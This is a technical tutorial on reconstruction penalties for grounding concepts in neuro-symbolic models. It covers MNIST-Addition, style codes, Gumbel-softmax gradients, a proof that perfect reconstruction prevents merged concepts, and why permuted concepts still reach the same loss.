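# Reconstruction objectives for grounding concepts in neuro-symbolic models

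## The decoder, the style code and the training loss

The neuro-symbolic models discussed here have two parts. A neural network, the concept extractor, maps an input x to a probability distribution over discrete concepts c, and a knowledge and inference layer applies fixed logical rules K to derive the label y from those concepts. In MNIST-Addition, the standard example, the input is a pair of handwritten digit images from MNIST, the concepts are the two digit classes, and the label is their sum. The training data give the sum for each pair but don't label the individual digits. The model can therefore predict the right sum from the wrong digits, for example by reading a 3 and a 4 as a 2 and a 5. Researchers call an extractor a reasoning shortcut if it fits the training labels as well as possible but its concepts differ from the true ones. A reconstruction objective adds another network,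 the decoder, which reconstructs the two images from the concepts, and adds the reconstruction error to the loss.

### One training step

Take an image pair that shows a 3 and a 4, with the label 7. The extractor outputs ten probabilities for each digit. Suppose that it puts 0.9 on "3" and 0.1 on "5" for the left digit, and 0.8 on "4" and 0.2 on "2" for the right one. The inference layer then adds up the probability of every concept pair that gives the right sum. In DeepProbLog, a widely used system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, the formula is

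p(y | x; K) = Σ_c u_K(y | c) · p(c | x)

where u_K(y | c) is 1 if the rules derive y from c and 0 if they don't (in tasks where each concept vector has exactly one label). The pair (3, 4) contributes 0.72 and the pair (5, 2) contributes 0.02, so the label 7 gets probability 0.74 and the label loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30.

So far this is ordinary training on labels. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, extend the extractor with a second output, a distribution p(z | x) over a style code z. This is a short list of continuous numbers meant to hold whatever the digit classes leave out. The model draws c and z from their distributions, or averages over them, and hands both to the decoder, which outputs a distribution over images. The reconstruction penalty is

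R(x) = −E[ log p_ψ(x | c, z) ], with (c, z) drawn from p_θ(c | x) · p_θ(z | x)

Here θ stands for the weights of the extractor, including its style output, and ψ for the weights of the decoder. The term log p_ψ(x | c, z) is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, E averages it over the draws of c and z, and the minus sign turns a high probability into a low loss. Averaged over a training set D of |D| examples, the combined objective to minimise is

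L(θ, ψ) = (1/|D|) Σ_(x,y) [ −log p_θ(y | x; K) + η · R(x) ]

with η as the penalty weight. The decoder and the style output get their gradients from R alone. The concept probabilities get gradients from both terms, and this is the whole point, because the label term by itself is indifferent between any two concept vectors with the same sum. The rules have no weights to train. Once training ends, prediction runs through the extractor and the rules as before, and the decoder can go.

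The recent survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) classifies this remedy as a change to the optimality condition. The rules and the data stay the same, but under assumptions given in the next section, an extractor that merges two digits into one symbol no longer reaches the lowest possible loss.

### What the likelihood becomes in practice

The decoder outputs one number x̂_i for each pixel i, rather than a full probability distribution over images. An assumption about pixel noise turns each number into a likelihood.

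If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance σ², then −log p(x | c, z) is the squared error Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)² multiplied by 1/(2σ²), plus a constant. Teaching code from Skoltech uses the squared error without the factor 1/(2σ²). If the decoder instead treats each pixel as a coin flip with probability x̂_i of being white, the loss is the cross-entropy −Σ_i [ x_i log x̂_i + (1 − x_i) log(1 − x̂_i) ]. Course code from the University of Cambridge uses this loss, with a sigmoid at the end of the decoder to keep every x̂_i between 0 and 1.

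Squared error falls to zero for a perfect copy, but cross-entropy doesn't if the image contains grey pixels. A pixel of brightness 0.5, for example, adds at least ln 2 to the loss, however good the decoder is. So a penalty that reaches zero in theory will, in a real run with cross-entropy, reach a minimum that depends on the images.

The scale of the reconstruction loss matters more. A pair of MNIST digits has 28 × 56 = 1,568 pixels. Suppose the squared error summed over them is 50 and the label loss is 0.30. Reconstruction then dominates the gradient. Averaged over pixels, the same error is about 0.03, and the label loss dominates. Choosing between summing and averaging therefore changes the balance by a factor of 1,568, while a search over η from 0.1 to 10 covers a factor of 100. The assumed variance σ² also rescales the reconstruction term, since it enters the objective only as η/2σ².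 A published penalty weight means little unless the reader knows how the code scaled the error.

### Why the concepts need a style code

Two digit symbols have 100 possible combinations, so a decoder that receives only those symbols can output at most 100 different images. The MNIST-Addition training set has 42,000 pairs, which vary in slant, stroke width and proportions. To minimize squared error, the decoder has to draw every "3" as the blurry average of all the images that the extractor classifies as "3".

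Even a decoder without the style code z provides some training signal. If the extractor gives 2s and 3s the same symbol, the decoder has to produce a blurred average of both shapes, and the error goes up. But thick and thin strokes also differ in many pixels, sometimes in more than a 3 and a 5 do. Without a style code, the penalty therefore favors any use of the symbols that explains pixels, including separating bold from light handwriting. The label loss discourages this where the rules are tight, but may not where they're loose.

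Marconato and colleagues assume that an image x is generated from ground-truth concepts g, which determine the label, and continuous style factors s, which are independent of g and do not affect the label. The extractor mirrors this structure, with c meant to recover g and the style code z meant to recover s. Their theoretical result requires an explicit assumption that the encoder and decoder both keep this separation, but the loss does not enforce it. A style code with enough capacity could also encode the digit's identity, which later sections discuss.

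*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Image-to-Image Reasoning Tasks* (2021) uses the same device in a model whose output is an image. An encoder reads symbols from the input picture, a symbolic algorithm transforms them, and a decoder draws the result. During training, an additional encoder extracts the style from the true output image and passes it to the decoder along with the symbols, so that the loss doesn't penalise a correct answer for being drawn in different handwriting.

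Some tasks need no style code. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) assume that the input depends on the concepts alone. In their toy experiment, the input is three bits, which the concepts can describe completely, and the label is the parity of those bits.

### Getting gradients through discrete concepts

A network learns through small changes to its weights, guided by how those changes affect the loss. This doesn't work directly when the model samples from a discrete distribution, because a slightly higher probability of "3" usually leaves the sampled symbol unchanged. *Discrete Gradient Estimation*, from the documentation of Storchastic, a software library for this problem, gives the example of a small autoencoder with a categorical code. The model can sample a category, decode it and compute the reconstruction loss, but that loss can't be used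 to train the encoder's weights without some form of gradient estimation. The style code avoids this problem. If z is Gaussian, the model can compute it as μ + σ·ε, with ε drawn from a fixed standard normal, so gradients reach μ and σ directly.

With few concept vectors, the clean solution is to avoid drawing altogether and write out the average:

R(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) · E_z[ log p(x | c, z) ]

The derivative with respect to each p(c | x) is then the decoder's negative log-likelihood for that c, so training moves probability towards the concept vectors that reconstruct the image well. The short paper by Marconato and colleagues states the penalty in this form, without z and with the sign flipped, as a term to maximise. The gradient is exact except for noise from the style code, which still has to be sampled. Computing it takes one decoder pass per concept vector, which means 8 passes for three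 bits and 100 for a pair of digits. For BDD-OIA, a driving data set whose scenes have 21 binary concepts, it would take 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, passes for a single image. The label term also sums over these vectors, but there DeepProbLog can exploit the structure of the rules by compiling them into a compact circuit, and a general neural decoder has no such structure to exploit.

When there are too many vectors to enumerate, the usual tool is the Gumbel-softmax. For a concept with probabilities p_1, …, p_m, it draws independent noise values n_i from a Gumbel distribution and computes

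c̃_i = exp((log p_i + n_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + n_j)/τ)

The result is a vector of positive numbers that sum to one. At a low temperature τ, it's nearly one-hot, with almost all its weight on one value sampled according to the original probabilities. At a high temperature, it's a smooth mixture. Since the noise comes from outside the network, gradients flow through the formula to the p_i. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* introduced the estimator under this name and stresses that it can be smoothly annealed into a true categorical draw. The straight-through variant feeds the decoder the hard one-hot vector but uses the soft vector's gradient in the backward pass.

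Either way, one decoder pass per image is enough. The gradient is biased, however, because it belongs to a slightly different model from the one with discrete draws. *The Concrete Distribution*, an online summary by borea17 of the closely related distribution of that name, describes the trade-off as low variance in exchange for bias. Lowering τ reduces the bias but makes the gradients noisier, so τ also has to be tuned. The score-function estimator (also called REINFORCE), which scales the gradient of log p(c | x) by the loss of the drawn c, is unbiased, but its variance is often so high that training is very slow.

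Training with these estimators can also get stuck in a way that matters for concept quality. The PyTorch forum post *Gumbel softmax VAE stuck in local minimum, codes too similar* describes an autoencoder that only had to copy ten one-hot inputs through a ten-valued code. It almost always settled on a solution in which several inputs shared a code. This is a single anecdote, and a bug in the user's program may have been the cause. Still, the penalty should exclude this kind of merging, and the problem involved no handwriting and no bottleneck. Even if the loss is lowest when each input has its own code, training may not find that solution.

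Feeding the decoder the probabilities themselves, say 0.9 on "3" and 0.1 on "5", takes the least computation, since it needs only one pass, with no sampling over concepts and no temperature. However, it changes the objective, because the log-likelihood at the average code isn't the average log-likelihood over codes. It also weakens the constraint, because ten probabilities that sum to one contain nine free real numbers, and a decoder can learn that 0.90 means an upright 3 and 0.85 a slanted one. It could even distinguish a 2 from a 3 when both get the same most likely symbol. A Gumbel-softmax at high temperature has a milder form of the same problem. If the purpose is to make the symbols carry the information, hard codes in the forward pass seem safer, though they make the gradient biased.

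### Plain and variational autoencoders

The penalty R(x) is that of a plain autoencoder: encode, decode, compare. A variational autoencoder adds a prior, a fixed distribution p(z) that the style codes should follow overall, usually a standard normal. Its loss includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between p(z | x) and that prior. With a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each coordinate j of z, the term is

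KL = ½ Σ_j ( μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j² )

The KL term is zero when the style code doesn't depend on the image, and it grows as the code becomes more specific to the image. The Skoltech implementation adds this term to the squared error. The negative of that sum is, up to constants, a lower bound on log p(x), so a variational autoencoder is a proper generative model that can produce a new image by decoding a z drawn from the prior. VAEL, which a later section covers, puts a logic program inside such an autoencoder.

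For concept grounding, the KL term's more useful effect is on the capacity of the style code. Averaged over the data, the term is an upper limit on how much information z can hold about x. Without it, nothing discourages the network from shrinking every σ_j towards zero and packing as much of the image into z as will fit. Because the KL term makes storing information in z increase the loss, the network may do better to store the digit's identity in c, where the label loss already requires it. The strength of this pressure has to be tuned. The β-VAE puts a weight on the KL term to encourage codes whose coordinates capture separate factors, but Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-VAE Reproducibility*, warn that this sort of unsupervised learning is brittle even on toy data sets.

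A fully variational model also needs a KL term for the concepts, which can do harm by favouring uncertain predictions. With a uniform prior over m values, this term equals log m − H, where H is the entropy of p(c | x). For a single digit, it is ln 10, about 2.30, when all the probability is on one value, and zero when the probability is spread evenly over all ten. The label loss counteracts this effect wherever the rules need a definite digit. A modeller who wants to limit the information in z without making the concept predictions less certain therefore has reason to weight the two KL terms separately.

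The formula in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* contains no KL term. As written, it's a plain autoencoder penalty with random codes.

### The 2023 implementation

Marconato and colleagues tested the penalty on digit tasks with small convolutional networks. One encoder reads both digits together as a 28 × 56 image. It has three convolutions with 32, 64 and 128 channels, each of which roughly halves the height and width, and a final linear layer that outputs 20 values, ten per digit. The other encoder, a per-object extractor, applies one network to each digit separately. This network has convolutions with 64, 128 and 256 channels and outputs ten values for each digit, and the model stacks the two results. The experiments that measured the effect of reconstruction all used per-object extractors.

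The decoder runs in the opposite direction, using transposed convolutions. These layers enlarge an image, whereas ordinary convolutions with stride shrink it. The weight counts below are calculated from the published layer sizes.

| Decoder step | Output (channels × height × width) | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reshape the 40 input values | 128 × 3 × 7 | none listed |
| Transposed convolution, kernel 5 × 4, ReLU | 64 × 7 × 14 | 163,904 |
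| Transposed convolution, kernel 4 × 4, ReLU | 32 × 14 × 28 | 32,800 |
| Transposed convolution, kernel 4 × 4, sigmoid | 1 × 28 × 56 | 513 |

Dropout with probability 0.5 follows the first two transposed convolutions. The 5 × 4 kernel is needed because the joint encoder reduces a height of 7 to 3 by rounding down, and a 4 × 4 kernel would restore it only to 6.

The first row must be missing a layer, because reshaping 40 numbers still gives 40 numbers, and the next layer needs 128 × 3 × 7 = 2,688. The missing layer is most likely linear, which would add about 110,000 weights.

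Twenty of the decoder's 40 inputs match the two ten-valued digit concepts. The other 20 are probably the style code, since the penalty gives the decoder only c and z, but the layer tables don't label them, and neither encoder table lists an output for z. The tables also don't specify which pixel loss or gradient estimator the experiments used, and the final sigmoid is compatible with both cross-entropy and squared error. Anyone reproducing the results has to take these details from the released code. They matter because whether the decoder received hard symbols or soft probabilities affects how much the penalty could have constrained the concepts.

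### Parameters, compute and tuning

The decoder adds a modest number of parameters at this scale. The per-object encoder has about 680,000 weights, and the decoder adds about 197,000 in its listed layers, or 307,000 with the linear layer missing from the list. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues list model size, compute and more complex training among the drawbacks of reconstruction.

The compute required depends mostly on how the concepts are treated. By the layer sizes above, one decoder pass takes roughly 7 million multiplications, against 23 million for encoding both digits. Adding a single pass per image therefore raises forward compute by about 30 per cent. Exact summation over all 100 digit pairs raises it to about 30 times that of the encoder, even though researchers chose this task for being small. Photographs require more compute because a decoder has to be much larger to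 draw a street scene. Most of what it learns to draw (sky, asphalt, the colour of parked cars) has no bearing on the label. The 2023 paper acknowledges that minimising the penalty can be hard for complex inputs, and its results table for BDD-OIA lists concept supervision and an entropy penalty but no reconstruction.

Tuning also adds computation, which is easier to overlook. Marconato and colleagues searched six values of η (0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10) and five learning rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². A full grid takes 30 runs for each predictor, before any repeats with different random seeds. Tuning the size of z, the temperature and any KL weights as well would multiply that number.

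A larger grid wouldn't solve the problem of choosing between runs, because the setting has no concept labels to show which weight gives the best concepts. Marconato and colleagues selected first on label F1 on the validation set (a score of how well predicted labels match the true ones) and then on the lowest penalty. A reasoning shortcut leaves label F1 intact, so the first criterion can't distinguish a well-grounded extractor from a shortcut, and it favours weights at which reconstruction interferes least with the label loss. When they combined reconstruction with other remedies, they fixed each remedy at its own best strength and searched only over a joint strength. This saves many runs, but the best weight for reconstruction may well change when a few concept labels or an entropy term are added to the loss.

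## Why perfect reconstruction rules out merged concepts

If the input has no style, the argument for the penalty takes only a few lines. In their short paper, Marconato and colleagues assume that an invertible function f turns each ground-truth concept vector g into exactly one input, x = f(g). Rebuilding x is then the same task as recovering g, and the penalty becomes

−Σ_g Σ_c p_θ(c | g) · log p_ψ(g | c)

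where p_ψ(g | c) is the probability that the decoder gives to the true concepts once it has received the learned ones. The sum reaches zero only if p_ψ(g | c) = 1 for every c that the extractor ever outputs for g. Suppose that the extractor outputs the same c for two different vectors g′ and g″. The decoder would need to give probability 1 to both, but its probabilities for any one c add up to 1. So an extractor that allows perfect reconstruction has to be injective, which means that different ground-truth vectors go to different learned vectors.

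Handwritten digits do have style. According to a footnote in the short paper, the results extend to this case with "minimal modifications". The extension appears in the longer 2023 paper and depends heavily on an added assumption.

### The proposition and its two assumptions

Proposition 6 in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* concerns the concept map α, the function from true to learned concept vectors that a deterministic extractor induces. Marconato and colleagues prove that α minimises the reconstruction penalty exactly when

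α(g) ≠ α(g′) for all g ≠ g′ in supp(G)

The support, supp(G), is the set of ground-truth vectors with non-zero probability in the training distribution. A map that merges two of these vectors, meaning it sends both to the same output, can't reach the minimum.

A concept map is deterministic only if the extractor assigns the same concept with probability 1 to practically every image of g, because p_θ(c | g) averages the extractor's output over all the ways of writing g. An extractor that labels upright 3s as "3" and slanted 3s as "5" therefore has no deterministic concept map, even if it is certain about each image.

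The first assumption, A1, is that the input determines its concepts and its style. Formally, x = f(g, s), where g is the concept vector, s is the style factors, and f is invertible and smooth in s. The same digit in the same handwriting always gives the same image, and no image can arise in two ways. This is a reasonable idealisation for MNIST, though some handwritten 1s and 7s look alike. It fails when a concept is hidden from view, such as a pedestrian behind a lorry. If two concept vectors produce identical images, they can share a learned vector without making reconstruction worse, so perfect reconstruction can't rule out that merger.

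In their survey, Marconato and colleagues replace A1 with the weaker requirement that the true concepts retain everything in the input that is relevant to the label. This is enough to define reasoning shortcuts, but a reconstruction argument needs a stronger requirement because the decoder must reconstruct the whole image, not only the part relevant to the label.

The second assumption, A3, is that the encoder and decoder keep concepts and style separate. (The proof does not use A2, which says that the rules give each concept vector exactly one label.) In the encoder, the learned concepts c depend only on g, and the style code z depends only on s. In the decoder, c alone determines which digits appear in the image and z alone determines how they look, so changing z can make a thin 3 thick but cannot turn it into a 2.

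### The proof

Start from the penalty averaged over all inputs. By A1, drawing an image is the same as drawing g and s and computing f(g, s), so

E_x[ R(x) ] = −E_(g,s) E_(c,z) [ log p_ψ( f(g, s) | c, z ) ]

A1 also allows the decoder's probability for an image to stand for its probability for the pair (g, s) behind that image. A3 then does two things. The encoder half makes p_θ(c, z | x) equal to p_θ(c | g) · p_θ(z | s), and the decoder half makes the probability of the pair equal to p_ψ(g | c) · p_ψ(s | z). The logarithm turns this last product into a sum, and the penalty splits:

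E_x[ R(x) ] = −E_g E_(c|g) [ log p_ψ(g | c) ] − E_s E_(z|s) [ log p_ψ(s | z) ]

The left term is the loss from the short paper and contains only concepts. The right term contains only style. The earlier argument still applies. If α sends g′ and g″ to the same c, then p_ψ(g′ | c) and p_ψ(g″ | c) can't both be 1, so the left term stays above zero. Conversely, if α sends each vector in the support to a different c, a decoder that inverts α gives each true vector probability 1, so the left term is zero.

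The published proof drops the style part and keeps the concept part as a lower bound on the penalty. This requires the style part to be non-negative, which isn't guaranteed, because style is continuous and p_ψ(s | z) is therefore a density, which can exceed 1. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017), which studies the same kind of loss in variational autoencoders, restricts the corresponding claim to discrete data and treats a continuous input as cut into arbitrarily fine cells. Doing the same here repairs the step. The change from images to pairs also adds a term for how f stretches space, but that term doesn't depend on the weights. The result holds even without this repair, because the two parts share no quantities under A3, so modelling style well can't compensate for losing information about the digit.

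In theory, any positive penalty weight η, however small, rules out merged concepts. The correct map minimises both the label loss and the penalty, so an extractor that minimises their weighted sum must minimise each of them. But real training only approaches the exact minimum, so it matters how much merging concepts increases the weighted sum.

### Remaining uncertainty as a lower bound

For a given extractor, let p(g | c) be the actual frequency of g among the inputs that receive c. The concept part of the loss then equals

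H(G | C) + E_c[ KL( p(G | c) ‖ p_ψ(G | c) ) ]

The first term, H(G | C) = −Σ_(g,c) p(g, c) log p(g | c), is the conditional entropy of the true concepts given the learned ones. It measures how much uncertainty about the true concepts remains after seeing the extractor's output. The second term, a KL divergence, measures how far the decoder's predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies. *ALICE* (2017), a paper on adversarial learning, proves this decomposition for reconstruction losses in general. Since a KL divergence is never negative, no decoder can push the concept part of the loss below H(G | C), and a decoder whose probabilities match the frequencies reaches it.

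The bound also covers non-deterministic extractors. An extractor that sometimes writes "3" and sometimes "B" for the same true digit loses no information about the digit, provided it never uses either symbol for another digit. H(G | C) rises when the extractor uses one symbol for two digits, by an amount that depends on how often this happens.

The bound also shows how much the result depends on A3. Without either assumption, a weaker inequality still holds, which Alemi and colleagues write as H − D ≤ I, where H is the entropy of the data, D is the reconstruction loss and I is the mutual information between the input and its code. Here the code is the pair (c, z), so the loss is at least H(X | C, Z), the uncertainty about the image that remains after seeing both parts. This inequality limits how much information the whole code can lose, but it does not determine whether the information is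 in c or in z, so only A3 extends the guarantee to the concepts.

### What it costs to merge two digits

Take single digits, with all ten equally frequent, and an extractor that gives 2s and 3s the same symbol but keeps the other eight digits apart. Eight times out of ten, the symbol identifies the digit and no uncertainty remains. The other two times, the digit is a 2 or a 3 with equal probability, and the uncertainty is ln 2. So

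H(G | C) = 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · ln 2 ≈ 0.14 nats per digit

A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If the extractor merges k of the ten digits into one symbol, the same calculation gives (k/10) · ln k.

| Digits sharing one symbol | Minimum extra loss per digit (nats) | Highest possible concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 80% |
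| 5 | 0.80 | 60% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10% |

These increases in loss are small compared with the loss for a whole image. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With the cross-entropy loss, a decoder that outputs 0.5 everywhere has a loss of ln 2 per pixel, or about 543 nats per digit, whatever the image shows. If training removed nine tenths of this, 54 nats would remain, and merging two digits would add about a quarter of one per cent. That increase is a fifth of the loss from a single pixel left at 0.5.

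The size of the total loss doesn't by itself weaken the gradient, since a constant part of the loss has no gradient. But many other improvements compete for the same weights, and most of them reduce the loss by far more than 0.14 nats. The loss is also a poor diagnostic. A run that ends one nat above the best possible value could, according to the table, have merged half of the digits into one symbol, or it could have perfect concepts and draw slightly crooked strokes.

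Unequal frequencies make the penalty for some mergers even smaller. If one of the two merged digits made up 19 per cent of the data and the other 1 per cent, the penalty would fall from 0.14 to about 0.04 nats. The penalty is weakest for rare concepts, which may be the ones that matter most in an application such as driving.

However, 0.14 nats is the minimum added loss from merging 2 and 3, and an ordinary decoder's loss is higher. To reach the minimum, the decoder has to assign equal probability to a complete, clean 2 and a complete, clean 3. A decoder that treats pixels as independent can't do this. Suppose that a 2 and a 3 in the same handwriting differ in 100 black-or-white pixels. The best such a decoder can do for the shared symbol is to output 0.5 at each of those pixels, which adds 100 · ln 2, or about 69 nats, to the loss for every 2 and every 3. Averaged over all ten digits, that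 is about 14 nats, a hundred times the minimum. A simple decoder therefore helps to separate concepts that look different, because blurring them together greatly increases the loss.

A better decoder may therefore weaken the pressure on the concepts. Autoregressive decoders, which generate each pixel based on the earlier ones, can represent "one or the other" without blur. Alemi and colleagues point out that variational autoencoders with such decoders can easily ignore their code entirely. In a toy experiment, they generated data from a hidden binary variable, with enough noise that an observation carried 0.5 nats of information about it. A model trained with the standard variational loss reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, yet its code had a rate (the average KL term) of only 0.0002 nats. Dozens of random initialisations gave essentially the same result. When they changed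 the loss to target a rate of 0.5 nats, the same model reached 0.4999 and recovered the two clusters.

The cause was the KL term, not the small number. With a sufficiently flexible model, each nat stored in the code lowers the reconstruction term by one nat and raises the KL term by one nat, so the total stays the same. The same happens with the merged digits if the model learns its prior over symbols. Separating the 2s from the 3s then lowers the reconstruction term by 0.14 nats and raises the KL term by 0.14 nats, so the objective no longer favors separating them. With a fixed uniform prior over the ten symbols, the KL term is ln 10 for any extractor that is certain of its output, whether or not it merges digits, so merging still raises the total by the full 0.14 nats. Proposition 6 concerns the plain penalty, so it doesn't automatically apply to a variational version.

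With concept labels for a test set, a modeller can measure merging directly. The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes a collapse score, 1 − p/m, where m is the number of concept values in the confusion matrix and p is the number of those values that the extractor uses at least once. Merging two digits out of ten gives a score of 0.1. If the extractor assigned the unused symbol to even one image, the score would fall to zero, while H(G | C) would barely change.

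### Whole vectors, and only those in the training data

The merged-digits calculation treated one digit as the complete concept vector. In MNIST-Addition, the vector is a pair, and Proposition 6 protects only pairs.

In one example from the survey, the training set has two kinds of digit pair: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. One shortcut maps 2 to "4", 3 to "1", 4 to "5" and 5 to "4". Both sums are still correct, although 2 and 5 share a symbol. Marconato and colleagues argue that a reconstruction loss excludes this mapping, because "4" would have to decode into two different digits.

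That is true if the decoder draws each digit from its own symbol. If the two kinds of example were equally frequent, the minimum extra loss would then be 0.5 · ln 2, about 0.35 nats per digit. But the condition in Proposition 6 allows the map, because (4, 5) goes to ("5", "4") and (3, 2) goes to ("1", "4"), which are different vectors. A decoder that reads both symbols together can draw the "4" as a 5 when the other symbol is "5" and as a 2 when it is "1". The decoder in the 2023 implementation reads the whole pair at once, so its design doesn't prevent this.

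With more varied training pairs, the condition on pairs can also protect single digits. If a per-object extractor merges 2 and 5, and the training data contain both (2, k) and (5, k) for some third digit k, the two pairs receive the same learned vector and the penalty can't reach its minimum. The full MNIST-Addition data contain all 100 pairs, so the condition protects single digits there. With few training pairs, a decoder that draws each object separately seems the better choice, because the proposition then applies to every digit that occurs in training, whichever digits it is paired with, provided that A1 and A3 hold for each object on its own.

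Even with complete data, perfect reconstruction leaves more possible maps for an extractor that reads all the objects jointly. For three bits, the map that outputs (g₁, g₁ ⊕ g₂, g₃), where ⊕ is 1 if its two arguments differ, gives each of the eight vectors a different output and so allows perfect reconstruction. But the second learned bit alone doesn't reliably indicate the second true bit. The label loss may exclude such a map, but the penalty doesn't.

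The penalty does not constrain concept vectors outside the support. If seven of the eight bit vectors occur in training, a joint extractor can map the eighth to a learned vector that already represents another one without changing the training loss. Under the survey's definition, a concept map is a reasoning shortcut even if it is correct on every training combination and goes wrong only on unseen ones. Unseen combinations are normal in large concept spaces. The driving data set BDD-OIA has only about 16,000 training frames, so more than 99 per cent of its 2.1 million concept vectors never occur in training. The rules exclude many of these vectors as impossible, but the extractor's behaviour on the rest depends on how the network generalises.

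## Why permutations of the concepts survive

Perfect reconstruction requires the extractor to give different concept vectors different codes, but it does not determine which vector gets which code. For example, a driving model might have two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light", and a rule that the car stops if either is present. If the extractor reports "red light" for every pedestrian and "pedestrian" for every red light, the car still stops exactly when it should. The decoder can also rebuild every image by learning to draw a person whenever it receives "red light".

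Marconato and colleagues use the same rule to show why misread concepts matter. In their example, an ambulance reuses the learned concepts with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. If the two concepts were swapped, the ambulance in an emergency would wait at red lights and keep driving when a person is on the road.

### Two models with the same loss

The general argument takes any trained model and builds a second one from it. Let β(c) be the label that the rules derive from the concept vector c, and let π be a label-preserving permutation, so that β(π(c)) = β(c) for every c. The second model applies π to the extractor's output and the inverse, π⁻¹, to the decoder's input:

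p′(c | x) = p_θ(π⁻¹(c) | x)  and  p′(x | c, z) = p_ψ(x | π⁻¹(c), z)

Its label probability is

Σ_c u_K(y | c) · p′(c | x) = Σ_c u_K(y | π(c)) · p_θ(c | x) = Σ_c u_K(y | c) · p_θ(c | x)

The first step only relabels the terms of the sum, and the second uses the fact that π preserves labels. In the reconstruction penalty, π and π⁻¹ cancel:

Σ_c p′(c | x) · log p′(x | c, z) = Σ_c p_θ(c | x) · log p_ψ(x | c, z)

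So the two models have the same label loss and the same penalty on every image. Adding images or changing the penalty weight η doesn't help distinguish the models, because their total losses remain equal. If the first model has the correct concepts, the second is a reasoning shortcut with the same loss.

This assumes that the networks can represent the second model. A general decoder can, but the extractor in DeepProbLog is more restricted because it predicts each concept independently given the image. If it spreads its probability over several concept vectors, permuting those vectors can make the concepts depend on each other, and the extractor can't represent that dependence. This problem doesn't arise when the extractor assigns all its probability to one vector, as the correct solution does for every image under the assumptions of the previous section. The two models therefore still achieve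 the same optimal value of the objective.

When the training data are incomplete, a permutation has to preserve labels only for the concept vectors that occur in training, so more permutations survive.

For some permutations, even the training process gives the correct solution no advantage. Exchanging "pedestrian" and "red light" means swapping two groups of output weights in the extractor and the matching input weights in the decoder. A standard random initialisation is equally likely to produce either arrangement, and the usual optimisers apply the same update rule to all weights, so a run is exactly as likely to end with the two concepts exchanged as with both correct.

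### Unsupervised disentanglement and symmetry

Locatello and colleagues proved a continuous version of this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). When data are generated from at least two independent hidden factors, infinitely many one-to-one maps mix all of the factors together but leave their joint distribution unchanged. A model built on the mixed factors generates exactly the same data, so no method can recover the original factors without a further assumption about the model or the data.

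A neuro-symbolic model also has the labels and the rules, which together exclude every permutation that changes a label. If the concepts are discrete, only finitely many permutations remain. The plain penalty has no prior over concepts, so a permutation may give a common concept the code of a rare one. A modeller who knew the true concept frequencies could exclude such permutations by adding the frequencies as a prior, but this would not exclude permutations that preserve them.

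*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. The paper treats the assignment of symbols to network outputs as a puzzle whose constraints come from the rules, and examines whether the puzzle has a unique solution. A symmetry of the puzzle is a permutation of the symbols that turns every solution into another solution. Most of the theory covers one-to-one assignments, which are the ones that remain when reconstruction works separately for each symbol.

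Takemura and colleagues prove that if a puzzle has a unique solution, swapping any two symbols breaks a constraint, but that the converse is false. In their counterexample, three outputs should receive the symbols 0, 1 and 2, and each symbol must exceed the previous one by 1, counting modulo 3. Swapping any two symbols breaks a constraint, but shifting all three by one gives 1, 2, 0, which satisfies every constraint. They also show that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete in general, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

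### Counting the maps that remain

In their short paper, Marconato and colleagues measure how much the penalty achieves by counting concept maps. They assume that every possible concept vector occurs in training and that the extractor can represent any map. Let S_y be the set of concept vectors that yield the label y, and |S_y| its size.

A map fits the labels if it sends every true vector in S_y to some vector in S_y. Each of the |S_y| true vectors has |S_y| options, and the choices are independent, so the number of maps is

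N(labels) = Π_y |S_y|^|S_y|

With perfect reconstruction, no two true vectors may share a code. The first vector in S_y still has |S_y| options, the second has one fewer, and so on down to one:

N(labels + reconstruction) = Π_y |S_y|!

Both counts include the correct map, so in each case the number of shortcuts is one less than the count. The second count equals 1 only if every label has exactly one concept vector, in which case the labels alone determine the concepts.

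The published class sizes give the following totals for an unrestricted extractor. The powers of ten and the reconstruction totals for the last two tasks were calculated by hand from the formulas.

| Task | Labels only | Labels and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits | 65,536 | 576 |
| MNIST-Addition, all 100 digit pairs | 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ |
| BDD-OIA, "move forward" and "stop" | about 10⁶⁹¹ | about 10⁵⁶⁹ |

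For one large class of n vectors, the penalty leaves a fraction n!/nⁿ of the maps, or roughly √(2πn) · e⁻ⁿ. This removes nearly all of them, but a very large number of wrong maps remain.

Perfect reconstruction also rules out mixtures of maps, which these counts don't include. With labels alone, the extractor can mix maps at random, for example by using one map for half of the images and another for the rest. Marconato and colleagues note that in probabilistic logic systems any mixture of optimal maps is itself optimal, so the number of solutions is infinite (although DeepProbLog can't express all of them). Under perfect reconstruction, every true vector needs at least one code of its own. There are only as many codes as true vectors, so each vector gets exactly one, and the remaining solutions are exactly the permutations in the table.

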